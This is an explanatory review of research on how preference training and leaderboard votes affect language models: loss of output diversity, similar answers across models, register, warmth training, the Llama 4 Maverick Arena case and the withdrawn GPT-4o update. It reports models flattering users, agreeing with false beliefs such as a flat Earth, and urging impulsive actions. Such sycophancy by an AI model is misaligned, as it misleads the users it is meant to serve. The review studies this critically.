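A single reward averages over voters who disagree. Suppose 60% of voters like brisk answers and 40% like chatty ones. With a β of 0.1, the model would give chatty answers less than 2% of the time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites Chakraborty and colleagues, who similarly concluded that training on a single reward can make the majority's preference almost completely dominant.

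The formula doesn't predict any narrowing among answers with equal rewards, because their relative probabilities stay the same. If a model can tell fifty equally good jokes about coffee, training should leave all fifty. In practice, chatbots tend to repeat one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by what they call typicality bias, raters' tendency to favour familiar text. They add this taste to the reward:

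r(y) = u(y) + α × ln π₀(y)

Here u(y) is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. The original model's probabilities serve as the measure of familiarity, since a model that has learned from a vast body of text gives conventional text a high probability. The optimum then becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the original model tells three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If γ is 2, training changes these shares to 78%, 20% and 2%. If γ is 5, the model tells the most familiar joke 97% of the time.

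*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, people tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a base model (one that has had only its initial training on text) assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

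This is good evidence that raters like predictable text, but it doesn't establish how much variety the preference removes. The estimates use an answer's average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.00285 on the total. With a β of 0.1, that would make γ about 1.03 instead of 6.7. The effect could still be large for one-line jokes, but it would be much weaker for long answers. The paired answers were also matched only on correctness. Clear or complete answers may be more predictable, in which case raters could be rewarding those qualities rather than familiarity.

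Errors in reward models could also narrow a model's answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Part of this drop is inevitable, because the ratings of such answers hardly differ and there is little for a score to match. But if a reward model gives different scores to equally good answers, training will amplify the difference as though people preferred the higher-scoring ones.

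Changing the prompt can easily recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers at once, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Training therefore seems to hide much of a model's variety without erasing it. Most people ask for one answer, however, so they still get less varied output.

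### Which stage of training narrows a model?

Early studies mostly attributed the loss of variety in models' output to preference training. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) compared 4,374 stories from successive OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote more generic and repetitive stories than its predecessors and barely adapted them to the kind of author requested. The paper suggests that too much alignment training may be the cause, but the models also differed in other ways. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and others, in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), research by Liu found that supervised training preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After training,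 the answers to between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions formed a single cluster of meaning.

Karouzos and colleagues got different results in their own experiment, which followed Olmo 3, a small model with published training data, through each stage of its development. At every stage they generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect on this diversity as a share of the base model's diversity.

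| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised training | Preference training | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples that two other language models wrote. The Instruct version started from the supervised Think model, then learned from a broader mixture of data, which restored some of the lost variety. Both versions used direct preference optimisation. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter more than the method.

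The stages happened in a fixed order, so the figures don't show what each would do alone. Supervised training had left the Think version with little diversity to lose. Preference training then removed about 11% of the diversity remaining in the Think version and 37% of that remaining in the Instruct version. The experiment isolates a stage of preference training but not the effect of human votes, because a GPT model had judged some of the Instruct version's training pairs.

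Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, so losing variety isn't always bad. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 38% remained on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions that had only reinforcement learning with automatic checks kept all their variety in creative writing but won only about half of these comparisons. The trained models also used more varied wording, so counting repeated phrases would not have revealed the loss.

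*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two other small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and measured how predictable their short stories were. When scored by an unrelated base model, OLMo-2's stories were 9% less surprising after supervised training and Zephyr's were 25% less surprising. Preference training added nothing to either drop. But it did make each family's stories more familiar to that family's fully trained model, accounting for about 45% of the total increase in familiarity in OLMo-2 and 33% in Zephyr. Preference training may therefore give a model a more distinctive style without making its writing more predictable in general. The evidence is weaker for Zephyr because its final model was scoring its own stories.

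Nik Khah and Bahreini also used each stage as a judge of stories from the other family, because developers often use AI judges in place of voters. When asked which of two stories was better, the trained judges did not detectably favor predictable writing more than before, and any increase was likely at most about 3 percentage points for an average pair. They did become more easily swayed by length, which could affect any model that learns from their choices.

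*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised training can increase or decrease the diversity of a model's answers, depending on the model and the training examples. A developer who wants more varied answers could therefore start by choosing more varied examples.

### Do different models give the same answers?

If many companies train on similar preferences, their models could come to resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues tested for this resemblance by having 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They converted the answers into sentence embeddings and measured similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o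 used some of the same phrases to advertise an imaginary range of iPhone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures lack a fair comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will be similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that the researchers picked out for having different ideas, the median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much of the apparent sameness comes from the shared request.

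Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, metaphors that models write about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the new data, from 15 models, 80.5% of answers used a river, and the rest were spread across many other images. In data that Jiang and colleagues supplied, 90.2% of answers used rivers and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers therefore form one main group instead of two, which makes them look even more concentrated. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example is not typical.

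Neither team gave people the same metaphor-writing task. Rivers are an old image for time, so human writers might use them often too. Neither team compared models before and after preference training, either. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities. Their results are therefore evidence that models resemble one another, but not that votes caused the resemblance.

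### Does training change a model's register?

Linguists can measure register by counting grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and pronouns, in many texts and applying factor analysis to their frequencies. In 1988 Douglas Biber used this method on English and found six dimensions of register. One runs from involved writing, such as a personal letter, to informational writing, such as a report. Another runs from phrases that depend on the situation, such as "over there", to explicit references.

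Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied Biber's dimensions to 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text, asked it to continue in the same style, and compared the result with the real continuation. On each dimension, the score was

score = average difference from the real continuation / standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts

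The division matters because human writers also change register partway through a text. The researchers then combined the scores into one distance, the square root of the sum of their squares. They repeated the procedure in Czech, using eight dimensions from earlier research on that language.

In English, most models moved towards informational writing and explicit references, even when the original text was informal. They had little trouble imitating narrative. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writers overall, and davinci-002, an older base model, did well on the dimension for explicit references, where most others failed. Milička and colleagues note that Reinhart and others also found base models closer to human style. In Czech, the best model was about as far from human writing as the worst models were in English.

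Llama 3.1 allows the cleanest comparison because its base and instruction-tuned versions share the same initial training. But the difference between them reflects all the later training, not just training on preferences. The instruction-tuned version also needed an extra instruction to continue the text, and it failed completely on some texts. This task tests how well a model can drop its usual register, so it doesn't directly measure how the model talks to users.

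The move towards informational writing suits some voters better than others. Findeis and colleagues found that more formal language had a positive strength in every set of MultiPref votes, from 0.10 to 0.13 for people and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo. But Arena's voters rewarded an informal tone, so training on their votes might move a model's formality in a different direction from training on AI judgements.

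### What is the assistant persona inside a model?

Training on one trait could affect others if a model's habits depend on a shared persona. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a connection inside two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model pairs of tasks, recorded which task it carried out, and used the choices to give each task a score, much as a leaderboard scores models from votes. They then searched the models' internal activity, a long list of numbers for each token, for a pattern that predicted the scores.

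The pattern predicted the scores of new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers strengthened it for one task and weakened it for the other, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they did the reverse.

The researchers had found this pattern with the default assistant persona, but it also worked when they told a model to play other characters. An "evil" character's task scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so assuming that the two shared the same preferences would have given predictions slightly worse than chance. Yet the assistant's pattern predicted the evil character's scores with a correlation of 0.24, and strengthening the pattern made the character more evil. Different personas therefore seem to use some of the same internal mechanisms for different purposes.

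This result makes it plausible that changing a persona could alter many behaviours together, but it doesn't show that preference training does so. Gilg and colleagues studied finished models and did not compare them before and after training on votes. The correlation of 0.24 is also modest, so other factors must account for much of what distinguishes the evil character.

### Training models to be warm

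Training a model on just one trait directly tests how that trait affects others. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. The rewrites showed more empathy, validated the user's feelings and used less formal language. The researchers then used supervised training on the rewrites for five models: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

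They tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warm models made 8.6 percentage points more errors on medical questions and 4.9 points more on general knowledge. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
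|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth is flat. The original model corrected the mistake, but the warm model sympathized and agreed. The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is well above most of these averages and probably describes particular models and conditions.

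Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **General damage.** Warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on school mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length.** Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
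- **Any change of style.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Depending on the model and the test, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.

The cold versions are the most convincing control because they had the same kind of training without the warmth. However, the researchers checked only 50 of GPT-4o's rewrites. If warm rewriting sometimes softened a correction, the models could have learned to soften corrections from the examples. That would make the problem easier to fix, since a developer could write examples that are both warm and frank.

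In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) pursue this possibility with examples in which the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays warm and calm. They also report that ordinary warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in refusals. The two findings are compatible if warm models still refuse plain requests but are easier to manipulate.

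The warmth experiment shows what could follow if votes pushed a model towards warmth. It contains no votes, so it can't show that preference training makes models warm or inaccurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, and mention the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, but they did not test this explanation.

### What else shapes a persona?

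Developers also choose a persona deliberately. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its written guidelines, asks for an "empathetic" and "engaging" model, and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. A company can write sample answers that follow such guidelines or use the guidelines to instruct AI judges, so a model's warmth alone doesn't show that human votes caused it.

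Written instructions can change a model's register even without training. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo a short instruction or the long one OpenAI had used in ChatGPT. With the long instruction, its English register was closer to that of the GPT-4 models than to its own with the short one. The registers of the Claude models, whose developer relied more on written principles and AI feedback, were mixed in with those of the GPT and Gemini models. This is slight evidence against a register specific to training on human votes.

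Training on text written by other models can also change a model's persona. A model that imitates another's answers can pick up its style along with its knowledge, even if nobody ranks the imitator's answers. This could explain some of the resemblance between models from different companies, as well as the large loss of variety in the Think version of Olmo 3.

The evidence on individual habits is mixed. Juzek and Ward's 2024 study, as summarised by Wu and colleagues, looked at 21 words that stood out in scientific abstracts. Comparisons between models suggested that preference training was a plausible reason for their overuse, but an exploratory study with human raters was inconclusive. Wu and colleagues also list closing offers of further help among the habits that make chatbots tiresome. Arena's votes probably didn't cause this habit, since Findeis and colleagues found that ending with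 a follow-up question had a slightly negative strength of −0.03. Paid raters or sample answers could still have encouraged it.

A developer could separate these causes by making three copies of one supervised model. The developer would train the first copy on human votes, the second on the same pairs with randomly chosen winners, and the third on the votes after adjusting them for flattery and length. Any difference between the first two copies would come from the voters' choices, not from the training procedure. Comparing the third copy with the first would show whether the developer could remove the voters' influence on flattery without making the model less accurate.

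## Have released models moved towards what voters like?

Experiments suggest what training on votes could do to a model, but finding out whether it has happened to the models people use requires looking at their history. In April 2025, Meta put a specially tuned chat model on Arena, and OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered its users. The best data since then show no general rise in sycophancy, and some companies have moved towards less sycophantic models.

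### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In its announcement, Meta gave an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place, but the score was for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable one. After Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

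Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions using the trait-strength formula they had applied to votes. A strength of 1 would mean that the Arena version showed more of a trait in every pair of answers, and −1 would mean that it showed less in every pair.

| Trait | Arena version relative to the released version |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.97 |
| Bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| Enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
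| Compliments on the user's question | 0.92 |
| Empathy | 0.84 |
| Admitting limits or doubt | −0.03 |
| Formal language | −0.37 |
| Conciseness | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.92 means that the Arena version was more complimentary in at least 92% of pairs. Long answers, heavy formatting and a very positive tone tend to win votes on Arena, so the differences are what one would expect from a model tuned for Arena's voters.

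It is harder to say how much of the gap in rank came from manner. With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from 2nd to 5th. That adjustment ignored tone, and the model's rank dropped again when Arena later added tone and emoji to it. Style control also assumes that a feature has the same effect for every model, so it may correct too little for a model that uses all these features heavily. Alternatively, the experimental version may have given better answers. Meta could have settled this by rewriting the released model's answers in the experimental manner and asking people to vote on both.

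The released model placed 32nd, but Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into one index, scored it above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its place doesn't show that it was weak. Its clearest weakness was with long texts, which Arena could not have detected because it limited prompts to 12,000 characters. On questions about stories of 120,000 tokens, Maverick got 28.1% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%.

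Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. It said Meta should have made clear that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its own policy (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The report also says that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on early problems in the software running the model.

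Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can choose a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers.

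Maverick is good evidence that a company can build a model with a crowd-pleasing style and reach the top of the leaderboard with it. But the version Meta released for download was plainer, so Maverick is weak evidence that released models have moved towards what voters like.

### Picking the winner from many versions

Meta had tried many other versions on Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million contests and 243 public models. They found that Meta had 27 unreleased models on Arena between January and March 2025, and Google had 10. Arena gave developers these scores privately, so the public never saw the losing scores. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose that Cohere has models on Arena.

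The highest of several scores is usually too high, because luck helps decide which version comes first. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but reported inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

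Arena's figure is about right if all the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes and a typical share of ties, chance alone moves a score by about 5 points, and the top scorer among 50 identical models would score about 12 points too high. But developers test versions that differ. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance adds an error of 6. The top scorer would then score about 42 points above the average version. A new set of votes would reduce that lead by only 3 or 4 points, because most of it reflects what voters prefer.

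Arena considers this a benefit. It argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and The Decoder quotes it as calling optimisation for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". That is reasonable if votes measure quality, but if the versions differ mainly in how much they flatter, choosing by votes selects the most flattering one, even if the developer never trains a model on votes.

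Arena also said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this response disappointing because it did not address the paper's point. A developer can still decide what to release after seeing the private scores. Maverick had also recently been an exception to Arena's publication rule.

Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, and chance often produces a gap of that size. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, but one pair is not enough to estimate how much versions usually differ.

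The two sides also disagreed about who receives Arena's data, although their numbers are close. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while fully open-source models had received 8.9%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%. Its figure included models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data are not. Singh and colleagues counted those separately, at 29.7%, so their total for both kinds of open model was 38.6%.

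Access to Arena data could help a developer because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

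| Arena data in the mixture | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting, meaning that a model improves on Arena's prompts without improving elsewhere. Arena objects that the experiment can't show what would happen on the live leaderboard, because no people voted in it. The MMLU column is also weak evidence of overfitting, because a real improvement in answering open questions might not raise a multiple-choice score. Open-ended prompts from another source, such as compar:IA, would have been a better comparison.

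### Climbing without changing the model

A model can rise in rank without its developer having tuned it to please voters. Fleisig and colleagues studied outright manipulation, in which the model's answers stay the same and someone interferes with the votes, the prompts or the list of competitors. In their Arena data, dishonest votes alone could lift a model by up to 20 places. The largest rise from combining methods was 45 places, but only nine models rose by more than ten.

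The researchers ran these simulations on old data. For ethical reasons they did not try to move the live rankings, where the far larger number of votes would make the same rise harder to achieve. Their experiments don't measure how far a change in a model's manner can raise its rank. Maverick is still the best-known example of that effect, but it was not a controlled experiment.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

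On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

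A small change in the balance can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal takes 0.2 points from a flattering answer and user feedback adds 0.5. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the total is

0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06

and training discourages flattery. If its weight falls to 60%, the total is +0.08 and training encourages flattery, although neither signal has changed its verdict.

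OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also added more recent data and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment testing each change separately. The thumbs-up signal probably played a role, but this is unproven.

The update passed OpenAI's main checks before release, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, whose thumbs-up ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and amount of use suggested that they liked it. This trial was a poor way to catch the fault because it relied on the same kind of judgement that had probably helped to cause it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

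By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, with one default personality.

User feedback apparently helped cause the problem and then helped reveal it. Flattery may please people in one conversation but annoy them over several days. Users can also explain what is wrong in a written complaint, but not by clicking a button. OpenAI's account doesn't establish which of these differences mattered, but either would be a reason to distrust short preference tests.

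The clearest documented case of user feedback pushing a released model towards flattery involved ratings from ChatGPT's own users, not Arena votes. OpenAI reversed the change within days. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

### Sycophancy across model generations

In April 2025, Arena remarked that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors, but it did not measure the trend. Companies already differed, since adjusting for tone lowered the rank of xAI's Grok-3 and raised that of Claude 3.7.

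Prolific has since looked for a trend in HUMAINE, using sycophancy scores assigned by language models. Across 51 models, the correlation between a model's sycophancy and the order in which it joined the benchmark was about +0.01. The rough 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 0.28, so a strong trend in either direction is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Prolific's figures on change over time start in mid-2025, so they would also leave out much of any rise during ChatGPT's first years.

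Yet flattery and padding may be deciding more votes. The share of HUMAINE contests decided on surface appeal has risen from 6.6% towards 9%. Prolific's explanation is that as models become more alike in substance, more contests are nearly tied, and surface appeal decides more of them. This is plausible. Suppose surface appeal decides 30% of near-ties and 3% of other contests. If near-ties rose from 13% to 22% of all contests, the share decided on surface appeal would rise from 6.5% to 8.9%, even if no model changed how it talks. HUMAINE also gives priority to matches between models of similar strength, so a change in the matching could have contributed.

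If crowding is the cause, the incentive to flatter voters is growing even though flattery is not. A developer whose model is well ahead on substance gains little by adding compliments, but one with four equally capable rivals could gain several places in the ranking.

So far, several companies have moved away from what voters like. Prolific reports that Anthropic's Claude models went in a single generation from a very wordy style, which people liked but which did poorly on tasks, to a more balanced one without the padding, and rose by more than ten places. An unnamed company's flagship went from being among the most sycophantic models in the benchmark to roughly neutral, also in one generation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were among the models that won most clearly on substance, with little flattery.

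Claude's rise shows that a model can please voters without flattering them. Voters reward substance more than sycophancy, so a company can move towards what they like by making its models' answers more useful. The change in style probably didn't account for the whole rise, because a new generation of models is usually also more capable.

A later audit also found a decline in sycophancy. Anthropic had automated investigators score its models from 1 to 10, where lower is better, in about 4,000 investigations per model. Wu and colleagues report that Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60. With that many investigations, the difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

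### Shared habits and different voices

Wu and colleagues reviewed the verbal habits of models from eight developers up to 1 October 2026. They made no new measurements, and for the newest models they relied largely on developers' documents and 28 online discussions and personal reviews. These sources can show what people complain about, but not how common the habits are.

Models from different companies draw some of the same complaints, about stock words, repeated explanations, excessive length and unearned validation. They also tend to make people's writing more uniform when they edit it. Sourati and others, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that rewriting by language models reduced the variation in the writing's complexity by 21% to 50%.

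Other complaints differ by model. A user of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found its prose denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models. Users of Grok 4.7 objected to long preambles and strained metaphors, and users of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to invented expressions and odd syntax. One person found that Gemini 3.8 Flash moralised when giving advice, and they preferred Google's older 3.1 Pro. Reviewers of Opus 5.5 mostly described clearer and less formulaic writing. Dense prose, odd syntax and moralising would be unlikely if companies were converging on one style that voters like.

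Developers also respond to complaints directly. In September 2026, OpenAI published examples of how it was trying to remove stock terms and awkward phrasing from its GPT-6 models, and Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 puts its main point earlier because users had found previous answers hard to understand. These changes could make models more alike, but critics of flattery and padding would welcome them.

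Models from different companies share many stock habits and often give similar answers to open-ended requests. Their answers still differ in length, warmth and sycophancy, and these traits can change sharply within one model generation. Nobody has shown that votes caused the shared habits, and training on one another's text could explain many of them.

A proper test would give the same prompts to every major model released since 2023 and measure whether the differences between companies' models have shrunk from year to year. Leaderboard records are a poor substitute, partly because old models disappear from the contests. Singh and colleagues found that by April 2025, Arena had stopped, or almost stopped, showing voters 205 of its 243 public models.

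## Can a ranking be designed to show the missing dimensions?

A leaderboard with separate scores for honesty and helpfulness tells readers more than one with a single score only if voters judge the two qualities separately. If voters call whichever model they like more the honest one, the extra score adds nothing. Before publishing such scores, a designer should check that each one measures the quality it is named for. Psychologists have had a method for this since 1959, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

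### Two qualities, two methods

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several qualities by several methods and comparing all the correlations in a multitrait–multimethod matrix. Suppose researchers measure the honesty and helpfulness of 50 models in two ways. Voters say which of two models was more honest and which was more helpful. Behavioural tests check whether an agent accurately reported what it did and whether it finished the task. The table gives invented correlations for three possible outcomes.

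| Scores compared | Two qualities, measured well | Halo effect | One general quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty votes and honesty tests | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Helpfulness votes and helpfulness tests | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Honesty votes and helpfulness votes | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Honesty tests and helpfulness tests | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Honesty votes and helpfulness tests | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
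| Helpfulness votes and honesty tests | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.75 |

The first two rows compare two measurements of the same quality, so they should have the highest figures. The next two compare different qualities measured in the same way. Their figures should be clearly lower, though they can be above zero because honest models may also be more helpful. The last two rows compare different qualities measured in different ways, so they should have the lowest figures.

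Under a halo effect, the helpfulness and honesty votes are almost interchangeable (0.90), although the test results for the two qualities are only weakly related (0.30). The honesty votes also follow the helpfulness tests (0.65) much more closely than the honesty tests (0.25). If models really differed in one general quality, the two sets of tests would be closely related too. HUMAINE's ratings can't separate these explanations because the same person gives all of them, but adding behavioural tests could.

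Each score should also agree with a repeat of itself more closely than with any other score, according to *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study that uses the same method. Unreliable scores pull the correlations towards zero. If honesty votes and honesty tests each had a reliability of 0.5, a perfect correlation between them would appear as only 0.5. Ratings of chatbots can be very unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people in the PRISM dataset gave identical content ratings that spanned the entire scale, and recommends repeating questions and varying their order.

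Small differences between the correlations mean little. With 50 models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.52 to 0.82 for a correlation of 0.70, and 0.08 to 0.57 for a correlation of 0.35.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied a version of this method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. "Bias" may cover several distinct faults, so the disagreement doesn't show that the tests are bad.

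Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When the researchers sorted scoring formats into only two groups, marked by a language model or not, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings. Behavioural tests can therefore have a halo effect of their own. If one AI judge marks both the honesty and the helpfulness tests, their results may agree because of the judge, so a designer should score at least some of the tests with automatic checks.

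### What benchmark designers leave out

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, with 29 experts sharing the reading. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 27% used examples chosen partly for convenience, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% included error estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. About 53% included at least some evidence of validity.

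These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reread 46 of the papers, the two experts' agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall pattern is too strong for such disagreements to explain.

The review makes eight recommendations. The second column shows how a preference leaderboard could follow them.

| Recommendation | On a preference leaderboard |
|---|---|
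| Define the quality and measure its parts separately | State whether a score means liking, honesty or finished work |
| Measure nothing else | Estimate how much length and layout affect the votes |
| Use representative tasks | Sample prompts from the people the ranking is for |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say which older votes a new ranking includes |
| Prepare for leaked questions | Keep some prompts out of the data that developers receive |
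| Compare models statistically | Publish margins of error and describe the voters |
| Analyse errors | Read a sample of votes that false answers won |
| Justify the claim of validity | Check scores against outcomes, such as whether code worked |

Arena already publishes margins of error and offers style control. The first and last recommendations would change its ranking most, because Arena would have to state what a win means and find out what happened after the vote.

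### Checks that need no right answer

Many prompts have no correct answer to check a vote against. Economists face the same problem when they ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner river. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) borrow the economists' solution of testing whether answers change when they should and stay the same when they should not.

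In one study, six language models advised a household on how to vote on water-quality policies, each with an annual tax lasting five years. Support should fall as the tax rises, even though nobody knows the right price. For a household earning $75,000 a year, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote every time in the first round of tests, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. At that price, Claude Sonnet 5 never did, and GPT-5.6 Terra did 8% of the time.

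Another test was based on scope, since improving a whole region should be worth at least as much as making the same improvement in one part of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight comparisons, although noise could explain some of the failures. The two newest models passed every scope test the researchers could score, but their answers implied values about four and six times those of the people in the original survey. Alexander and Kling point out that passing shows a model's answers are coherent but doesn't show they are right.

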